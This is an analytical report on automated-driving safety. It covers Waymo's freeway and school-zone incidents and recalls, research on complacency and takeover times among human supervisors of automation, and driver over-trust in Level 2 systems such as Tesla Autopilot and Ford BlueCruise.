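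On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction covers both driverless testing and the taxi service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The agency judged that Waymo's earlier corrections had not stopped the "recurrent incursions". Waymo then paused freeway trips everywhere, which affected service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It told reporters that the incursions were "largely isolated incidents" and reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes.

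Twenty-four entries in just under seven months are too many to call isolated, especially since five happened on one day in April and seven on one day in May. The absence of collisions is somewhat reassuring, but it did not resolve the DMV's concern about workers on foot and vehicles in closed lanes.

Waymo filed its second freeway recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it still had no fix, so the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. The DMV has set no date for lifting it. Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

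### Hand signals and floodwater

Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day for junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had been obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November.

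A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing truck assumes that the last instruction still applies. Waymo has not published a detailed account of the collision, but the fault looks related to the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded what it had just recorded about the woman. In both cases the car needed to retain information during a brief interruption.

The May 2026 recall over flooded roads involved a different weakness. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on faster roads, a Waymo might detect a flooded lane that it possibly could not cross, slow down, and then drive into the water anyway. The perception software had therefore worked at least in part. RTTNews' *Waymo Recalls 3,800 Robotaxis Due To Flood Risk* (2026) reports that cars got stuck in floodwater in Austin and San Antonio, and that an empty one washed into a creek.

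NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) lists 3,791 affected systems. By 20 April Waymo had updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service, but on 11 May it was still developing the permanent remedy. Restricting where and when the cars drive is the quickest way to protect people while engineers work on the cause. But it doesn't make the cars better at judging water, so it works only as long as the company can predict where and when roads will flood.

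### One fault in many cars

The seven cars near San Francisco on 18 May are a clear example of a common-cause failure. If a fleet entered closed lanes once a week on average, and each entry were independent of the others, the chance of seven or more entries on a given day would be about one in five billion. These entries were not independent, because the cars ran the same software on the same day in the same area, and if one of them would misread a row of cones, the next would too.

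Human drivers also share weaknesses, and a badly marked closure can mislead many of them. But they differ in experience and attention, so some will notice that the driver ahead has made a mistake. Cars running identical software vary much less. However, a repair can also reach every car. Waymo updated 3,067 systems to address the school-bus fault in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers.

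A common-cause failure can happen without a software mistake. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other vehicles. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

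Remote staff can quickly fall behind when many cars ask for help at once. Suppose they can answer 200 questions a minute and normally receive 50. If a power cut raises the number to 300, the backlog grows by 100 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes for an answer. Stopping to ask may be the cautious choice for each car, but together the stopped cars block the streets, and perhaps a fire engine's route.

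### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The Santa Monica Daily Press's *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* summarises what the NTSB has found so far. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the street, passing between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 miles per hour, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and later moved the car to the side of the road.

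Waymo presents the case as a success. It reported that the car had braked to under 6 miles per hour before it hit the girl, and estimated from a model that an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit her at about 14. The company called this reduction in speed a "material safety benefit" (Education Week, 2026). The comparison is reasonable for the moment when the girl came into view, since software reacts faster than people.

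In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough before the collision, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. The car was traveling below the 25 mile-per-hour limit, but the collision happened only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mile-per-hour school zone.

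A small difference in speed could have changed the outcome. With steady braking, stopping distance is proportional to the square of speed. The distance needed to slow from 17 to 6 miles per hour is therefore proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, and a car that started at 15.9 miles per hour (the square root of 253) would have stopped completely in the same distance. This calculation is rough, because a slower car would also have arrived later, with the girl in a different place. But Waymo's figures and NHTSA's question can both be sound, because the car may have reacted better than a person once it detected the girl, while a careful parent driving past the same queue might already have been going slower.

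### Good rules in conflict

Several of these failures began with a rule that engineers had good reason to adopt.

| Case | Aim that prevailed | What the car should have done |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Avoid violent braking for false alarms | Brake as hard as possible when a collision is imminent |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Leave the traffic lane after a collision | Stay still when a person may be under the car |
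| Waymo, school buses | Avoid blocking priority vehicles | Stay stopped while the bus is signalling |
| Waymo, freeway works | Avoid other hazards on the freeway | Keep out of closed lanes |

Testing each aim by itself would not reveal a conflict between two aims. A system with 100 aims has 4,950 possible pairs, and which aim should take priority may depend on the situation. For example, a car should sometimes enter a closed lane if a police officer waves it in. Fixing the conflict in one pair, as Waymo did for school buses, does not fix the other pairs.

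Repairs can also be incomplete because a company usually writes a fix for the cases it knows about, such as ramp closures announced in advance, and learns whether the fix covers other cases only when the cars encounter them. After the June update, three months passed without a reported freeway incident. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed in that time, so it is unclear whether this was progress or luck.

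### Why cases do not give a rate

Almost every case here also lacks a count of how often the cars faced the situation in which they failed. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the school-bus fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Peña has put the fleet's school bus encounters at "thousands" a week. At 2,000 a week, there would have been about 14,000 encounters over those seven weeks, or about one citation per 1,200 encounters. But many of those buses were presumably moving or had no signals on. If only a tenth were loading or unloading, the rate would be one in 120. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed to calculate the actual rate.

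The figure for human drivers is also incomplete. The survey of bus drivers counts cars that passed illegally but not cars that stopped, so it can't show how likely a human driver is to pass a stopped bus. Waymo may well be right that its cars do better, but these figures are not enough to show it.

The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Reuters counted 19 school-bus violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Even if each violation had an 11% chance of hitting someone, there would be a 5% chance of 25 violations without a collision. For the 11 freeway incidents in October and November, a 24% risk per incident would give the same 5% chance, and the figure would be higher if several cars entered the same closure together. The true risks are probably far lower because the cars can still detect people and brake, but so few incidents add little evidence for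 that.

When Cruise recalled its cars in 2023, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The range is wide because a single event provides little evidence about frequency. Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week in late 2025. At that pace, a fault this rare would still cause such a collision once every 5 to 50 weeks.

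The cases that reach investigators are not a fair sample. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and Austin's school district reported violations to the federal agencies. Where buses have no cameras, the same mistake may leave no record unless the company reports it, so Austin's large share of the known cases may be due more to the cameras on its buses than to how Waymo's cars drive there.

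## Experiments on people who supervise automated driving

Uber relied on the employee in its Tempe test car to step in when the software failed. Researchers had warned about jobs like hers long before. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining work harder for the person doing it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

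Engineers automate the tasks they can, which leaves people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people who only watch lose the ability to take over, because physical skills and knowledge both fade without use. When they do have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour.

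A more reliable machine makes both problems worse, since its supervisor gets less practice and has less to notice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also argued that if a plant could become dangerous within a few seconds, too fast for a human backup, its response had to be automatic. In her view, if engineers could not provide that and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Level 2 cars fall short of this standard because their drivers, unlike airline pilots at cruising altitude, may have only a second or two to respond.

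### Complacency in the laboratory

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested part of this argument with 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, the participants did a tracking task and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

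After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had stayed equally reliable throughout were substantially worse at catching its misses than people whose routine had varied. This happened with both the low-reliability and the high-reliability routine, so steady behaviour may make people complacent even when a machine often fails. A driver who takes the same assisted car on the same commute every day sees very steady behaviour.

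When the participants had only to monitor the systems, they caught the failures very well, no matter how reliable the routine was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, likewise concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affected both experts and novices, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

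This finding may not apply to Level 2 drivers, whose only job is to watch the road. People who watched for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car got worse at it as time passed. They also reported a high workload and stress, so they did not simply have too little to do. A road may be much harder to monitor than a few gauges, because a hazard can look like almost anything and appear almost anywhere.

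### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

Complacent people in these experiments failed to notice problems. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, found that drivers can also notice a hazard and still fail to act. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 employees of the carmaker Volvo, none of whom worked on developing automation.

In each experiment, a Volvo SUV steered itself and followed a lead car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph) for about 30 minutes. The researchers told the drivers to supervise the car throughout and said they could steer or brake at any time. Then the lead car swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The drivers could have glimpsed the obstacle on a curve 14 seconds before they reached it, but the lead car then hid it until the swerve, which left them about three seconds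 to react.

The first experiment had 30 drivers, who received only brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention. All of them looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 looked away for more than eight. The longest glance away lasted 39.6 seconds, while the driver gazed at the middle of the steering wheel. One person was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The SUV braked by itself in this experiment, and only one driver had begun to steer before it braked.

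The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, because the SUV would neither brake nor warn them. They received fuller instructions, and the car reminded them when they looked away for too long. Sixteen read a two-page manual about the system's limits. The other 60 had half an hour of training with videos, which explained that the car could not detect objects on the road. The car also reminded half of these 60 to keep their hands on the wheel.

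| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes on the road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |
| All | | | 21 of 76 (28%) |

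Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to wrong expectations. A driver who sees an obstacle still has to realise that the car will not avoid it. One man was about to steer round the bag but stopped because he thought the car would do it. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 for those who did not crash.

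Over-trust means relying on automation more than its abilities justify. It delays even an alert driver's response. If a driver has three seconds to avoid an obstacle and waits one second to see whether the car will brake, only two seconds remain to steer around it.

Attention still played some part. In the last five seconds, about six of the 16 trained drivers who crashed (38%) glanced away from the road, compared with 7% of the trained drivers who avoided the obstacle. In about 15 of the 21 crashes, the driver looked ahead throughout those five seconds. Some of those drivers may have looked at the obstacle without taking it in, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Victor and colleagues consider this possibility but think a wrong prediction is more likely. The trust ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because drivers gave them after the event, when trust was an easy explanation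 for a crash.

The 28% is also uncertain as an estimate for real roads. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 39%. The drivers knew they were in an experiment, researchers sat in the car with them, and the obstacles were soft. Two of the five drivers in the manual group who crashed said they had decided not to intervene, and some drivers mentioned that hitting the target would probably not be dangerous. People might try harder to avoid a real car. Whatever the exact percentage, the most important finding for design is that a camera can confirm that a driver's eyes are on the road but not that the driver is ready to act.

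### How long a takeover takes

A Level 3 driver may look away from the road, so safety depends on how quickly they can resume driving after an alert. *"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h (75 mph) on a three-lane motorway while the drivers did a visual task on a tablet. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and would alert them if it needed help.

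After about 15 minutes, a tone sounded and the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a crash in the lane. Half of the drivers had five seconds before reaching it, and half had seven. A comparison group drove the same road manually, without a tablet or a warning tone.

| | Five seconds | Seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking, average (standard deviation) | 2.1 s (0.3) | 3.1 s (0.7) |
| First steering, average (standard deviation) | 2.3 s (0.7) | 3.7 s (1.3) |
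| Average peak acceleration after a takeover | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration of manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers who had more time to take over took longer to respond. They also drove a little more smoothly, but even with seven seconds they braked or swerved about three times as hard as the manual drivers. Only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a vehicle in the blind spot could have caused a second crash. The comparison does not isolate the effect of automation, because the manual drivers had no tablet to distract them. The analysis also included only 28 drivers who used automation and 13 who drove manually.

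In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 such experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The experiments gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The range is so wide mainly because the experiments differed greatly in what people had to do and how quickly they had to do it. The longest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown, while people in another experiment who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite earlier work in which the median times of drivers without time pressure were 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than those of drivers under pressure. A driver who had time to check the mirrors may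 therefore have a longer takeover time than one who had to swerve.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

If a car gave every driver 2.72 seconds to take over, a large share of them would not have enough time. Even if it gave them much more than the average, some would still need longer, because most takeover times are fairly short but a few are very long. For a group of drivers who average three seconds, the table shows how many would need more than seven or ten seconds if their times followed a skewed curve (a log-normal distribution) or a bell curve.

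| Shape and standard deviation | More than 7 seconds | More than 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, 1.5 s | 1 in 260 | 1 in 650,000 |
| Skewed curve, 1.5 s | 1 in 47 | 1 in 370 |
| Skewed curve, 0.75 s | 1 in 5,500 | 1 in 3.7 million |

All three groups have the same average takeover time. With a ten-second warning and a million takeovers a day, the first group would have one or two late takeovers a day and the second about 2,700. Halving the spread of takeover times would prevent far more late takeovers than making every driver slightly faster.

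Zhang and colleagues found that groups that took longer to respond on average also varied more (the correlation was 0.82), so the average gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers are. But they warn that crashes may depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot establish a safe warning time. The experiments had about 35 participants each on average, so most would not have included a driver as slow as the slowest in 370. Studies also excluded drivers who did not react at all from their averages, although these drivers are the most likely to crash.

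Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed warning time can suit all drivers and situations. Drivers may take a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. This is sensible in principle, but the prediction has to be accurate for the slowest drivers, who are the hardest to predict. The car must also detect the problem early enough. At 120 km/h, giving ten seconds of warning means recognising a closed lane or a crash from 333 metres away.

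### Does a second task slow the takeover?

Researchers disagree about how much a driver's activity before the alert affects takeover time. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, from November 2025, states that second tasks generally lengthen the takeover, though the effect differs between people. Zhang and colleagues found that the kind of task made a large difference. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average, while a hands-free visual task added 0.29 seconds. Listening tasks and mentally demanding ones had no clear effect.

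The extra time for a handheld device probably comes from having to put it down and move the hands to the wheel. But Gold and colleagues found no significant difference when they gave half of their drivers a handheld tablet and fixed the other half's to the centre console. With only 28 drivers, they could easily have missed one. Liang and colleagues disagree with Zhang's review on mental load, and report in their own review that demanding tasks tend to lengthen takeovers.

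Part of the disagreement may come from the alarm. A loud tone alerts drivers to the problem, so it matters little if their minds are wandering. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) studied steering failures that came with no alert. Drivers' response times depended on both their mental load and the severity of the failure. A model built from these results predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. Silent failures are the normal case at Level 2, where the system may not detect its own errors, so a phone call that makes little difference at Level 3 could still be dangerous at Level 2.

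### Reminders and driver-facing cameras

Reminders change where drivers look. In Victor and colleagues' first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at a time. In the second, which added reminders and a manual, none of the 16 did. For the typical driver, the share of glances away that lasted over two seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%.

It is less clear how many crashes the reminders prevented. The drivers without reminders had a car that braked for them, so nobody knows how many would otherwise have hit the obstacle. The 28% crash rate shows that reminders are not enough, but it might have been much higher without them.

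The experiment gives a more direct test of the hands-on-wheel reminders, because drivers with and without them faced the same obstacles. Nine of the 30 drivers with reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without. This suggests that holding the wheel does not make a driver steer, but the groups were too small to be sure. The results are compatible with the reminders lowering the crash rate by up to 16 percentage points or raising it by up to 29.

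In the second experiment, a researcher in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered the reminders. An automatic system has to monitor the driver with a camera, which can fail. In *Adaptive automation*, a simulator study, the eye tracker sometimes lost track of the driver's eyes and worked less well for some people than for others. Warning drivers whenever the tracker loses their eyes would annoy attentive ones, but waiting longer would miss some distracted ones.

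### Training and practice

The training in Victor and colleagues' third experiment described almost exactly the kind of obstacle the drivers later met, yet 16 of the 60 drivers (27%) crashed. That rate was only slightly lower than the 31% among drivers who had only read the manual. For some drivers, half an hour of smooth driving seems to have outweighed what they had learned up to two weeks earlier. This fits Bainbridge's warning that people forget classroom knowledge they have not practised using.

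DeGuzman (2019) reported a more encouraging result from 16 drivers who had learned to recognise situations in which automation would predictably fail. They put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner in those situations than when the failure was unpredictable. Because all 16 had been trained, the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the training. The result suggests that drivers can prepare for a failure if they can see a sign of it on the road, but many of the failures that matter most, such as mechanical faults and software errors, have no such sign.

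Practice with takeovers helps in the short term. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about one second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. But practice with one failure may not carry over to another. In Victor and colleagues' second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Although the drift had shown that the car could make mistakes, five of the 16 hit a bag in its path 15 minutes later.

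### Changing the driver's role

Victor and colleagues say that a car should either not rely on the driver at all or be designed to leave no doubt that the driver is in charge. One way to keep the driver in charge is cooperative steering, in which the driver keeps steering and the car adds force to the wheel to help. A driver who is already steering doesn't have to decide whether to start. Victor and colleagues recommend research on cooperative steering but did not test it, so their results give a reason to try it but little evidence that it works.

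*Adaptive automation* tested a different division of work, in which the person drives and the automation switches on when an eye tracker finds that they have looked away. The machine is the backup, so nobody has to watch it for hours. But each test drive lasted less than six minutes, on a track with no other road users or obstacles. Participants received a score for their second task but no penalty for leaving their lane. According to the study's discussion, this scoring may have encouraged them to neglect the road.

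A system's name could also affect what drivers expect of it. In Victor and colleagues' first experiment, the instructions called the SUV "a self-driving car". In the second, they called it a "Supervised AD-car" (AD stands for automated driving) and said that the driver had to supervise continuously. Drivers paid more attention in the second experiment, but the researchers had also added the manual and the reminders, so the name may have had no effect. In the third, the most urgent reminder called the system "Autopilot", which does little to suggest that the driver is in charge. To measure the effect of a name, researchers would have to change only the name.

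### What simulators and short sessions leave out

Only five of the 129 experiments in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used a real car. Drivers may respond less urgently in a simulator than on a road because nobody can get hurt. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are better for finding which conditions slow people's responses than for measuring exactly how many seconds those responses take.

Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, with an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's 2.72. But most of these people were probably professional test drivers watching the road. If so, their times are weak evidence of how quickly an owner who is reading a message would take over.

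Drivers can also perform better in laboratory sessions than they would in daily use. Most of the experiments in Zhang's analysis tested each participant under several conditions, so many drivers had already practised and knew that another takeover was coming. Recent work still uses short sessions. *How Can I Trust You?*, published in December 2025, studied how risk and early or late failures affect trust. Its 40 participants, who had little or no experience of automated driving, each completed three drives of about 15 minutes.

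Owners can go much longer without seeing a dangerous mistake than the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment did. Those drivers saw one after half an hour, and more than a quarter of them already trusted the car too much. If a car makes one dangerous mistake every 12,000 miles, an owner who drives that distance each year, at an average of 30 miles per hour, will see one about every 400 hours of driving.

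## Driver over-trust on public roads

Google saw over-trust among its own staff in the autumn of 2012. Employees from outside the self-driving project volunteered to use its Lexus test cars for the freeway part of their commute. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial. The volunteers merged onto the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they must be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew they were on camera.

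Over the following weeks, some of the volunteers stopped watching the road. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, later described test users napping, putting on make-up and fiddling with their phones (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*). All the volunteers said the system made the commute less stressful and tiring.

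Google considered features that would keep drivers engaged, but decided to build cars that needed no driver, partly so that they could carry people who cannot drive. The trial is weak evidence by itself, because Google was explaining a commercial decision and its account omits the number of volunteers and how often they looked away. But the volunteers had promised in writing to pay attention and knew about the cameras, so ordinary owners would probably do no better.

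### The first weeks with a new system

Later studies measured the same behaviour. In 2021 Alberto Morando and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published an analysis of 290 occasions on which drivers switched off Autopilot, the Tesla system that steers within a lane and controls speed. Before switching it off, the drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving than they did afterwards. Traffic may explain part of the difference, since drivers often take over when driving requires more attention, for example at an exit.

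*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week trial by IIHS and MIT's AgeLab, in which 29 people in three groups drove Volvos with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. The researchers compared how often drivers did something distracting, or had both hands off the wheel, with the system on and off. In two groups, this became more likely with Pilot Assist on in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

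The groups used different versions of the software, but each had only nine or ten people, too few for the researchers to tell whether the software caused the differences. The researchers also did not randomly assign drivers to use Pilot Assist on a given stretch of road, so some may have switched it on because they wanted to send a message. In that case, the system did not cause all of the extra distraction, though it still made it easier to drive distracted without consequences.

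In a companion study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* reports that they responded in about three seconds on average, usually soon enough to stop the warnings from escalating. A driver who responds quickly has learned how the warnings work but may still not be watching the road between them. Some drivers deliberately evade the attention checks.

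### What owners think their cars can do

In 2022 IIHS published a survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. One question was whether they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The percentages come from IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), and the sample sizes from the survey's abstract, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*. The last column allows only for sampling error.

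| System | Users surveyed | Comfortable treating the car as self-driving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors Super Cruise | 200 | 53% | 46% to 60% |
| Tesla Autopilot | 202 | 42% | 35% to 49% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | 202 | 12% | 8% to 16% |

Chance cannot explain the gap between ProPILOT Assist and the other two systems, but differences in the systems' design or in their buyers might. The survey's abstract warns that the owner populations differ, and Cadillac and Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers in age, income and enthusiasm for technology. Drivers may also feel comfortable reading a book at the wheel without doing it, although users of all three systems said they were more likely to eat or text with the automation on than when driving unassisted.

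Super Cruise and Autopilot can both lock out a driver who fails to pay attention. About 40% of their users said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart, according to Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022). So a large minority of regular users had been locked out for what the system registered as inattention.

IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024. Of the first 14 systems, from nine carmakers, it rated 11 poor, two marginal and only one, Lexus Teammate, acceptable (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). The ratings cover a system's design, so they do not show how often its users crash.

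### Williston and Mountain View

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The driver died. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing traffic, and the NTSB found that the driver had enough time to see the truck and act. In 37 minutes of Autopilot use on that trip, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

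On 23 March 2018, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane on US Route 101 in Mountain View, California, and into the wedge of road where an exit lane splits off. The car accelerated to about 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier, whose crash cushion nobody had repaired after an earlier collision. The driver did not brake or steer, and he died. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

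Autopilot failed to detect an obstacle in the Florida crash and steered towards one in the California crash. The NTSB blamed over-reliance on Autopilot in both cases and criticised Tesla for a system that let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

### 956 Autopilot crashes

Two crashes are too few to show how common this pattern is. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles, and *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. Investigators examined 446 in detail, using video and vehicle data where they could, and relied mainly on Tesla's accounts for the other 510.

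They set aside 377 crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or relevant, or the evidence was unclear. The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

For 109 frontal crashes, the investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

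| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 70 mph, a car covers about 156 metres in five seconds, so in more than half of these crashes the driver had plenty of room to brake or change lanes. In 82% of 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver did not brake or started less than a second before the crash. In 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all.

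Another 111 crashes involved confusion about which systems were switched on. Turning the wheel firmly enough switched off Autopilot's steering but left the cruise control on. Some drivers apparently did this without realising, and the car drifted out of its lane with nobody steering. In 43 of the 55 such cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the crash came less than five seconds later. Other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering while the driver made a correction and then resumed. But Autopilot resisted the driver's hand and then switched its steering off, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

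NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate in many places. It also found that the drivers who crashed had met Tesla's requirements for engagement, so the car had detected no problem and the system had kept operating.

The analysis includes only crashes, so it leaves out the occasions on which a driver on Autopilot noticed a hazard and braked. People driving without assistance also hit things they had ample time to see. So although the investigation is strong evidence that Autopilot's checks did not keep drivers attentive, it cannot show whether Autopilot raised or lowered the number of crashes.

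### The recall and the doubts about it

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2.03 million cars, covering every US model with Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It remedied this with a software update that, among other changes, made the attention alerts more prominent. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

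That figure counts installations, so it doesn't show whether drivers now watch the road. On 25 April 2024, the day it finished the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In one test condition, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began between the updated and older software, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

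The 20 crashes do not prove that the update failed. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types (frontal collisions, loss of grip and accidental cancelling of the automatic steering) in the year to August 2023, about 18 a month. Twenty in the four months after the recall, about five a month, would be a large fall if the count were complete. But the update reached cars gradually and reports arrive late, so a fair comparison would need the miles that updated cars drove on Autopilot.

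### Glances too short to set off an alarm

Most of the cars in the Autopilot investigation measured attention mainly by the driver's hands. Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on approved roads, uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. This should be a better test, but two fatal crashes in early 2024 showed its limits. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both.

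On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, towards a Honda that had stopped in its lane. The car ahead of the Ford swerved around the Honda, but the Ford hit it without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died. The crash closely resembles Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments.

The Ford's camera system recorded where the driver looked during the last five seconds. He was looking back and forth between the road and the central screen, which was probably showing directions to a charging station. Each look at the screen lasted between 1 and 1.6 seconds. The car travelled about 167 metres in those five seconds, and his three glances at the road totalled at most 0.4 seconds. The system still classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. He later told Ford, perhaps sincerely, that he was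 "definitely paying attention to the road".

BlueCruise had warned the driver twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Its timer measured continuous time with the eyes off the road, so a brief glance forward reset it. The NTSB concluded that the system should instead add up short distractions over a longer period. Even that would not identify a driver who looks at a hazard and wrongly expects the car to deal with it, as some drivers did on the test track.

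Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars and killed the drivers of both. It was traveling at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and had probably been using a phone. The camera system could not reliably tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object in the same line of sight.

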